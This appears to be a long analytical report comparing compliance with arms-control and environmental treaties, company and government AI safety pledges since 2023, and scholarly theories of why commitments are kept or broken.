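The timing of the two treaties weakens the case for inspections that comes from comparing them. Soviet leaders broke the biological ban during the Cold War. The chemical ban took effect more than five years after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Russia was poor, relatively open and receiving Western aid. Nobody knows whether the Soviet government would have agreed to a chemical ban with inspections, or obeyed one.

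Chemical weapons are also easier to count than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of them to affect a battle, and they are stored in bunkers that are visible by satellite. Biological weapons need far less material, and a country can destroy its stock and grow another later, so inspectors would mostly have to verify what the country knows and intends. Civilian work overlaps with both kinds of weapon, but more deeply with biological ones. A chemical plant's records can show whether its ingredients match its products, but a laboratory studying a dangerous germ may do nearly the same experiments to develop a vaccine as to develop a weapon.

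Military value is a less convincing explanation. The United States saw little military value in either weapon when it agreed to give them up. The Soviet Union kept investing in biological weapons, and fear of American cheating may have been part of the reason. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans had a secret programme too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991. His account alone is thin evidence, but it suggests that inspections might have reassured the Soviet side as well as exposing its weapons programme.

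Comparing cases within each treaty is a better test, because more of the circumstances are the same. In Syria, inspectors failed to stop chemical attacks or to find the hidden weapons until the government fell. But they oversaw the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and they never certified Syria's declaration of its weapons as complete. Without the inspectors, Assad would have had much more to use, although the threat of air strikes also helped bring about the removal.

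Inspectors in Iraq showed that they can uncover a biological weapons programme, at least a large one in a defeated country with little power to refuse them. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave UN inspectors powers far beyond those in the 2001 draft. Iraq denied having made biological weapons, but the inspectors found that it had imported much more laboratory material than its hospitals could use. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had run an offensive programme.

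The Soviet programme was far larger than Iraq's and would have been hard to hide from inspectors with the kind of access they had in Iraq. But the Soviet Union would never have granted that access, and few states would today. The weaker visits proposed in the 2001 draft might have missed a small programme but still made one as large as the Soviet Union's much riskier to run.

Inspections thus explain much of the success in destroying declared chemical weapons, because they let each country see that the others were disarming too. They have revealed less about hidden weapons, which outsiders have learned about mostly through an accident, insiders who talked, or new governments that opened their predecessors' files.

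## AI safety pledges by companies and governments since 2023

AI safety promises are only a few years old, and at first none of them had inspectors, penalties or legal force. Companies made many of them, whereas states made the promises on climate finance and nuclear disarmament. A company can act faster than a state because it needs no legislative vote, but it can also withdraw a promise faster.

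### What companies and governments promised

| Date | Who made the promise | Main content | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 to July 2024 | 16 companies, to the White House | Eight commitments on testing, security and openness | None |
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, at Bletchley Park | Identify shared risks and develop policies on them | None |
| May 2024 | 16 companies, in Seoul | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that are too risky | February 2025 for the framework |
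| May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, in Seoul | Work on shared thresholds for severe risks | Proposals before the February 2025 summit |
| February 2025 | About 60 countries, in Paris | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | None |
| February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, in New Delhi | Spread the benefits of AI more widely | None |

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, mark AI-made sound and images, report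 on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the government created no way to monitor the commitments.

The United Kingdom held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there, including those of the United States and China, agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write policies based on those risks, but set no limits or dates. Four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

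Companies made their strongest promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. A safety framework is a company's policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable. The companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

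Outsiders cannot easily hold a company to this promise. Each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments have a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate". The companies also said that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would explain any changes publicly. A company that weakened its framework could therefore argue that it had not broken the Seoul commitments.

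### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues examined how far the 16 companies had kept their promises to the White House. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For the commitment on model weights, for example, the three indicators were whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

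A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 54%, or 53% in the longer version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). None of the other ten companies scored above 54%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

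Scores also differed widely between commitments:

| Promise | Average score | What explains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark AI-made sound and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks automatically |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Share non-public information with governments (one indicator) | 13% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point |

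(The paper also gives 23% for model weights in one place, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, though it may still have done so. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that kept its model weights on isolated servers and screened its staff carefully, but told nobody because the details could help a thief, would score zero out of three for security. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that companies often bury or delete relevant documents, so their search may have missed some.

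Scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They relied on the companies' own documents rather than leaks or news reports, so a company that described good practices but ignored them could still score well.

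A zero for rewarding people who report flaws is more informative than a zero for security. Companies can have good reason to say little about their security, but a reward works only if outsiders know about it. Half the companies show no sign of offering one for their AI systems, so they probably don't offer one.

The study cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had a commercial reason to do anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. Some promises also suited some signatories badly. For example, companies that mostly don't develop models promised to secure model weights.

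### The safety frameworks due in February 2025

By March 2025, about a month after the deadline, ten of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul had published a safety framework. This count comes from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

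Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16, had also published frameworks, making twelve in all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the same twelve in December 2025, so none of the remaining companies from the original 16 had published one by then. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

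The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Those ten included Meta and xAI, which had published documents, so the grades reflect what the frameworks contain as well as whether they exist. The group found every company's risk thresholds vague, but it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons.

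Some frameworks added conditions that were not in the Seoul text. Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

The French research group SaferAI produced a more detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. None reached 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could check. Most used phrases such as "may consider" when describing a pause.

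These criteria are demanding for an industry with only a few years of practice, and the SaferAI team scored documents rather than conduct. But a framework that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by adopting commitments that other companies have already made.

### Weaker promises to pause

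Some companies have since loosened their frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but by August it said only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as a model that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It later replaced this with a reference to "historical rates", which is harder to measure. The company also began allowing itself to justify a model's release partly by how little risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they note that a company's internal practice may be stricter than its public text.

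The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backtracked. OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently. Anthropic had replaced its commitment with a conditional one.

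Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the index, using evidence up to early June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights. Anyone can check the finding about pauses by comparing the old and new frameworks, so it depends less on the reviewers' views than the grades do.

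Provisions tied to competitors' behaviour can lower standards across the industry. Suppose companies A and B may each drop a safeguard if the other lacks it. If A drops it under commercial pressure, B may follow without breaking its own framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has argued, however, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if less careful ones carry on. Both concerns are reasonable, and a single company cannot resolve the conflict between them by rewriting its own policy.

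### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they might be and set out the safeguards each level needed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the main promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. If tests showed, for example, that an upcoming model could help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to stop until it could prevent misuse and theft of that model.

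Anthropic described its safety policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". But Stelling and colleagues quote a passage from the policy, before its 2026 revision, that allowed an exception. If a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act.

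Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had confirmed it would no longer keep its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when their abilities outran its safety measures. The new policy lists recommendations for the whole industry separately from the company's own plans. Anthropic now promises to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with outside review of some of the reports. According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), the reports will come every three to six months, and the company also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

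Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) describes how the new policy still allows a pause, but only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The old trigger was whether particular safeguards were ready, which outsiders had some chance of checking. The new trigger depends mostly on the leaders' judgement, and a company in second place would have no duty to pause, however dangerous its model was.

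Anthropic's two main reasons were "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that promises made by one company alone no longer made sense in these conditions. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". For example, if three companies are close to building a dangerous model and only the most careful one stops, a company with weaker safeguards may still build it a few months later. The careful company will meanwhile have lost revenue, researchers and influence over the rules.

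The argument depends on the other companies continuing at the same speed. If they learn from the leader's models, or if a public halt frightens governments into acting, a pause by one company could slow the whole field. Anthropic could also have foreseen competition when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to stop when safeguards are inadequate matters most when a company would lose the most by stopping, because that is when it has the most reason to break the commitment.

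The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely went further and accused it of breaking its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Mowshowitz also asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

Whether this was a breach depends on which promise is meant. The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why, and Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining itself at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. But anyone who had relied on the old pause commitment, such as an employee who joined because of it, lost what they had been promised. Anthropic has also kept revising its policy, and by July 2026 it had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision since February.

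### Which pledges have become law

The European Union and California have turned parts of these pledges into legal duties. The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through society. These developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers the models they use internally.

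| Company pledge | European Union | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have a safety framework | Signatories of the Code must supply one to the AI Office | Large developers must publish one |
| Test for severe risks | Developers must evaluate their models | Developers must describe their testing in the framework |
| Protect model weights | Developers must have adequate cybersecurity | Developers must describe their protections in the framework |
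| Report serious incidents | Developers must tell the AI Office | Developers must tell the state's emergency services office |
| Hold back models that are too risky | Signatories of the Code may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable | No general duty, but a company must follow its own framework |

The penalties differ greatly. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, which equals the maximum California fines for 600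 violations.

California's law makes some promises riskier to break, which gives companies a reason to word them vaguely. A company could be fined for carrying on after stating "we will pause", but probably not after stating "we may consider pausing". According to Stelling and colleagues, it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can also change its framework, though California requires it to publish the new version and justify any important change within 30 days. Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, but the timing alone does not show that the law influenced the revision, and the company gave other reasons.

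The EU AI Act itself requires companies to test and secure their models, so the European rules rely less on what a company chooses to write. But under the Act's Code of Practice, the company still proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Legal deadlines seem to have led some companies to publish fuller safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did so as American and European deadlines approached, even while several of them weakened their promises to pause. GovAI reports that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar state law. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI. The early pledges were therefore useful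 even where companies failed to keep them, since legislators could adapt practices that the industry had already called feasible.

### What governments did about their own promises

In Seoul, governments also agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These would cover models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human control by deceiving people or copying themselves.

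The ministers' statement was much softer than the announcement. In the version reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers "plan to collaborate" on thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. No government had an assigned share of the work, just as none had an assigned share of the $100 billion climate finance goal. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement.

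The Paris summit in February 2025 ended without shared thresholds. France, the host, had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the summit's main statement dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs and energy use. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had done the most to start government testing of AI models, refused to sign it for different reasons. Vice President J. D. Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement did too little to address national security and global governance.

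The United States did sign the declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, but the declaration was voluntary and also set no limits on dangerous models. Companies at the summit made new pledges to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These pledges are useful, but much easier to keep than a promise to withhold a model.

Governments did better on promises that involved research and meetings. They had said in Seoul that they looked forward to a full international scientific report on AI safety before the Paris summit, and the report came out in January 2025. Several countries set up AI safety institutes, and the United States hosted a meeting of their network in November 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the American institute test their models. The British and American governments later dropped "safety" from their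 institutes' names but kept the institutes open.

No government clearly broke its Seoul promise on thresholds, because ministers had promised only to work towards proposals. The EU has since gone further than the summit text by giving itself power over models sold in Europe. But governments still share no definition of an intolerable AI risk, so a model that one company considers too dangerous to release may fall within another's limits.

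## Why states fall short of what they agreed

Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about why governments fail to do what they agreed to. The remedy depends on the reason. If a government misreads a vague clause or cannot afford to carry it out, other countries can offer clearer wording or money. If it breaks an agreement because it gains by doing so, they have to make the consequences more severe.

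### Unclear terms, weak capacity and slow change

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They admit nobody can prove this. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the kept promises against the broken ones. They defend the assumption as plausible and useful. A government usually works out what it wants before it signs. On the first ozone treaty, for example, the US State Department had to clear its position with nine other bodies, including NASA and the budget office. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it routinely, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade their colleagues.

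Chayes and Chayes think states that fall short have seldom decided to cheat. One common cause is unclear language, because negotiators often cover a disagreement with words that each side can read in its own way. More detail helps only up to a point, since precise rules create loopholes. World trade rules banned import quotas, so the Nixon administration had Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limit their exports.

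Another cause is limited capacity. Any state can obey a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, because it only has to refrain from testing. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% is much harder to keep, because the government has to change what power companies and drivers do. That takes laws, technical staff and money. It also takes years, during which the economy or the technology may change.

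Chayes and Chayes conclude that a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance, which may be well short of perfect. They prefer to solve problems through discussion and help, and they call the effort to write sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time" (quoted in *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement*, 2006).

Their theory rests mostly on examples, and some cases fit it badly. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol set limits on air pollution for 2010, mainly in Europe. Some countries missed their limits even though the terms were clear and they had enough time, and countries with more political capacity did not comply better than the rest.

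### Easy treaties and deep ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that states generally comply with treaties and rarely punish each other for breaches, but reject the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. They argue that compliance is high largely because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway.

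They call the amount of change a treaty requires its depth. In the earlier lake example, the soft treaty has no depth, and the strict one has a depth of 30 tonnes per country. Countries would keep the soft treaty without a penalty, but under the strict one, each country would save money by cheating while the others cleaned up the lake.

If this is right, deeper agreements should have stronger enforcement. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and strength of enforcement in a set of environmental agreements, so depth statistically accounts for about 55% of the variation in enforcement. This strong link does not show that enforcement made the deeper agreements work, because governments may accept penalties mainly in agreements they already expect to keep.

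Part of the dispute is about the word "enforcement". Lawyers tend to think of penalties written into a treaty, while Downs counts any harm a state expects to suffer for breaking it, such as a cancelled loan, a halt to talks on another subject or a matching violation by the other side. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes the argument in the 1996 article that expected retaliation helped the United States and the Soviet Union keep some arms agreements that had no formal penalties.

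Enforcement is also unnecessary for some agreements. If countries agree on a common procedure for emergencies at sea, none of them gains by using a different one. Enforcement matters when each country benefits from the agreement but would benefit more by cheating while the others complied. The threatened penalty then has to exceed the gain from cheating, and much depends on how soon the others would notice.

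Suppose a treaty between two countries is worth 3 a year to each. A country that cheats in secret gets 5 a year until the other finds out. The treaty then collapses, and each gets 1 a year from then on. Let *d* be the value today of a benefit of 1 next year, and *n* the number of years the cheating stays hidden. Keeping the treaty pays if:

*d*^*n* ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

A government with a *d* of 0.9 gains from cheating only if it can hide it for at least seven years, while a less patient government, with a *d* of 0.8, needs to hide it for only four. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even without a new penalty, because they shorten the time that cheating is likely to stay hidden. The illegal production of CFC-11 went on for about six years before anyone reported it, and the Soviet biological weapons programme went on for well over a decade before a defector revealed its scale.

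### Agreements that members gain by keeping

The threat to abandon a treaty works less well when many countries share the benefit. If one country pollutes, the others would hurt themselves by polluting in return. They also cannot stop that country from benefiting when they clean the air. The economist Scott Barrett therefore studied which agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

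In a simplified version of Barrett's argument, ten countries can each cut their pollution at a cost of $35 million, and each cut is worth $10 million to every one of the ten. No country would cut alone, because it would lose $25 million. If all ten cut, each gains $100 million, or $65 million after its own costs. But a country that stops while the other nine keep cutting gains $90 million and pays nothing.

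Suppose treaty members cut pollution only when doing so benefits them as a group. The treaty then needs at least four members, because three cuts bring each member only $30 million, which is less than a cut costs. With exactly four, each member gains $5 million. All four stay, because if one left, the other three would stop cutting and everyone would get nothing. A fifth country would gain only $15 million as a member, compared with $40 million as an outsider, so it stays out. The treaty is therefore stable with four members and produces a total gain of $260 million, compared with $650 million if all ten countries took part.

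Penalizing outsiders can change this result. In the example, membership always costs a country $25 million. If members refuse to trade with outsiders and this costs an outsider more than $25 million, every country will want to join. Four countries may not trade enough with the rest of the world to impose that cost, but eight or nine probably do, so such a treaty needs a large group to start with. Barrett used this reasoning to explain the success of the Montreal Protocol, which banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty.

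The Kyoto Protocol's penalty affected only countries that stayed in the treaty. A country that exceeded its emission limit for 2008–2012 had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in December 2011 that it would leave, so it never faced the penalty. A treaty with strict penalties and an easy exit may lose the members the penalties were meant for.

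### Domestic politics and signing for show

All these theories treat a state largely as one actor with one set of interests. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 1988 that a government always negotiates in two places, abroad with other governments and at home with legislators, companies and voters. It can make a promise sincerely and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam called involuntary defection. For example, the US president supported the nuclear test ban treaty, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

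Other governments may know in advance that a state will struggle to keep a promise. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway, and no president ever sent it to the Senate.

Domestic groups can also make a government keep its word. Dai has studied how they enforce agreements that have no penalties of their own. For this to work, the people who lose from a breach need votes, access to the courts or some other way to put pressure on the government. Americans who lived near chemical weapons depots could press Congress about the smoke and the leaking shells. Farmers in Malawi who lose when a donor misses its climate finance target have no vote in that donor's elections. This may be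 one reason donors often pay late.

Some governments sign without meaning to comply. Chayes and Chayes accept that this happens with human rights treaties, which a state may join to please a group at home or abroad. Signing brings immediate praise, and there is usually no serious penalty for ignoring the treaty. The 1984 UN Convention against Torture may be an example. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, one study found less torture in countries a year after they signed, while another found that signing made torture more likely. The researchers who compared these studies suspected that some authoritarian governments had signed for the immediate political benefit.

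### What 224 studies of treaties found

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a review that tried to replace such examples with all the statistical evidence. Over ten years they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, Hoffman told readers of Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

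*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the studies for policymakers, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. They linked the world trade agreement of 1947 to less child labour, although this was not its purpose.

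The researchers also compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. They counted fines and expulsion from treaty bodies as enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. They had planned this comparison in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not choose it after seeing the results.

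But very few treaties support the finding on enforcement. Down To Earth reports enforcement provisions in nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental ones and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement therefore depends on two environmental treaties out of 33. Anything else those two share, such as rich members or well-measured pollutants, could explain their better results.

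The evidence is weaker still for arms control. The review leaves out treaties between two countries, such as New START. None of the security treaties it covers had enforcement provisions, so its advice to add enforcement to such treaties is extrapolated from other fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members suspend a violator's rights, so it was either missing from the sample or did not meet the definition of enforcement. The convention would also be hard to study statistically, because only eight countries declared chemical weapons.

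The pooled results do not show how large the effects were in practical units. The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and torture, so the researchers converted the results into Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut violations by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, and another finds a cut of 20%, with a standard error of 10 points. The Z-statistics are 4 and 2, so the treaty with a tenth of the effect scores twice as high because its effect is estimated more precisely. On that definition, the review is better evidence of which kinds of treaty had a detectable effect than of how much they achieved.

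A treaty can also work without its effect showing up in such studies. They often compare members with non-members, but every country has joined the Montreal Protocol and almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so there are few or no non-members to compare. In human rights, monitors have become better at finding abuses and apply stricter standards than they once did, so a country's record can look worse even if its conduct has not changed.

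In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier answers the title question with "Not really." This contradicts the review's own results for trade and finance, and the review has too little data on arms control to support or contradict the answer. It is best supported for human rights treaties, which researchers have studied heavily and which rarely carry penalties.

### Did the treaty change the state, or did the state choose the treaty?

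Even a clear difference in compliance between members and non-members may not be due to the treaty, because the countries that joined may be the ones that already meant to comply. Statisticians call this selection bias. Suppose 90% of the countries that accept a rule follow it, compared with 40% of the others. The rule might have raised compliance by 50 percentage points, or it might have had no effect.

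Two political scientists, Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein, argued about this over Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for trade and other everyday transactions with foreigners. New members could put off accepting it indefinitely, and many waited decades. Researchers can therefore compare countries that had accepted Article VIII with countries that had not, and the same country before and after it accepted.

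In 2000 Simmons found that countries that had accepted the IMF's Article VIII were much less likely to restrict payments, even after accounting for economic conditions. She argued that a public legal commitment deterred governments from going back on it, because investors and other governments would notice.

Von Stein replied in 2005 that the IMF had encouraged countries to accept the duty only once they had removed their restrictions and seemed unlikely to need them again. Acceptance would then pick out the reliable countries without constraining them. Economic data do not capture everything that made a country reliable, such as its leaders' determination. Von Stein used a statistical model that tried to account for such hidden factors, and found that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

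Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection bias is a problem but disputed von Stein's result. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A country may join because it already intends to keep the rule, and its membership may then lead it to keep the rule through a later crisis. They also said that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors were distributed. When they compared countries that had accepted Article VIII with similar countries that had not, they found an effect close to the original one.

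Neither method fully solves the problem. Matching similar countries removes differences that researchers can measure, but von Stein worried about the ones they can't measure. Von Stein's model deals with those hidden differences only if its assumptions about them are right, which nobody can check directly. The IMF data are unusually good, covering many countries over several decades, with a clear date on which each accepted the duty. Even with these data, specialists could not agree on the effect of Article VIII, so they have little chance of measuring the effect of a disarmament treaty with two members.

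Selection may also explain why the measured effects of treaties in Hoffman's review were largest at signing, much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations changed how governments behaved. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed soon after changing their policies for other reasons.

### The cases compared

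The table compares eleven promises on the features that matter in these theories. "Assigned shares" means that each party knew what it had to do itself. "Verification" means outside checks as well as the parties' own reports.

| Promise | Result | Assigned shares | Clear terms | Deadline | Verification | Cost of breach | Domestic approval | Change in circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
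| $100 billion climate finance goal | Met two years late | No | Partly | 2020 | Donor reports, OECD tally | Criticism | Yearly budgets | Changes of US government |
| Montreal Protocol limits on CFCs | Largely kept | Yes | Yes | 1996 or 2010 | National reports, air measurements | Possible loss of trade rights or funds | Ratification, national laws | Substitutes became available |
| Payments to the ozone fund | About nine-tenths paid | Yes | Yes | Three-year rounds | Fund accounts | Mainly criticism | National budgets | New chemicals added |
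| Non-Proliferation Treaty, no new nuclear powers | Largely kept | Yes | Yes | On joining | Inspections | Sanctions, rivals may arm | Ratification | Cold War ended |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, disarmament | Not achieved | No | No | None | None | Criticism | Ratification | Cold War ended, rivalry returned |
| INF Treaty | Missiles destroyed on time, later Russian breach | Yes | Yes | 1991 | Inspections until 2001 | Other side could leave | Ratification | China not bound |
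| Parallel cuts of 1991 | Large cuts, Russian total unknown | Each named its own | Partly | Mostly none | None | Other side could reverse | None needed | Soviet Union collapsed |
| New START | Limits met on time, treaty expired | Yes | Yes | 2018 | Inspections until 2020 | Other side could leave | Ratification | War in Ukraine, China's build-up |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, declared stocks | Destroyed up to 16 years late | Yes | Yes | 2007, extended to 2012 | Inspections | Possible loss of rights | Ratification, yearly budgets | Russian economic crisis, local protests |
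| Biological Weapons Convention | Huge secret Soviet breach | Yes | Partly | 1975 | None | Complaint to the Security Council | Ratification | New genetic techniques |
| Seoul pledge to publish AI safety frameworks | Ten of 16 companies had done so a month after the deadline | Yes | Partly | February 2025 | None | Criticism | Company leaders | Stronger competition |

Chayes and Chayes's theory fits the late destruction of chemical weapons best. The delays had mainly practical causes, and Russia and the United States finished destroying their declared stockpiles after other treaty members gave them more time and, in Russia's case, money.

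Donors missed their climate finance goal, and free riding and domestic politics explain this better than vague terms or a lack of means, especially in the case of the United States. The vague terms made the goal easier to meet, and donors could afford to meet it, since the shortfall in 2020 was less than 0.05% of their combined national income.

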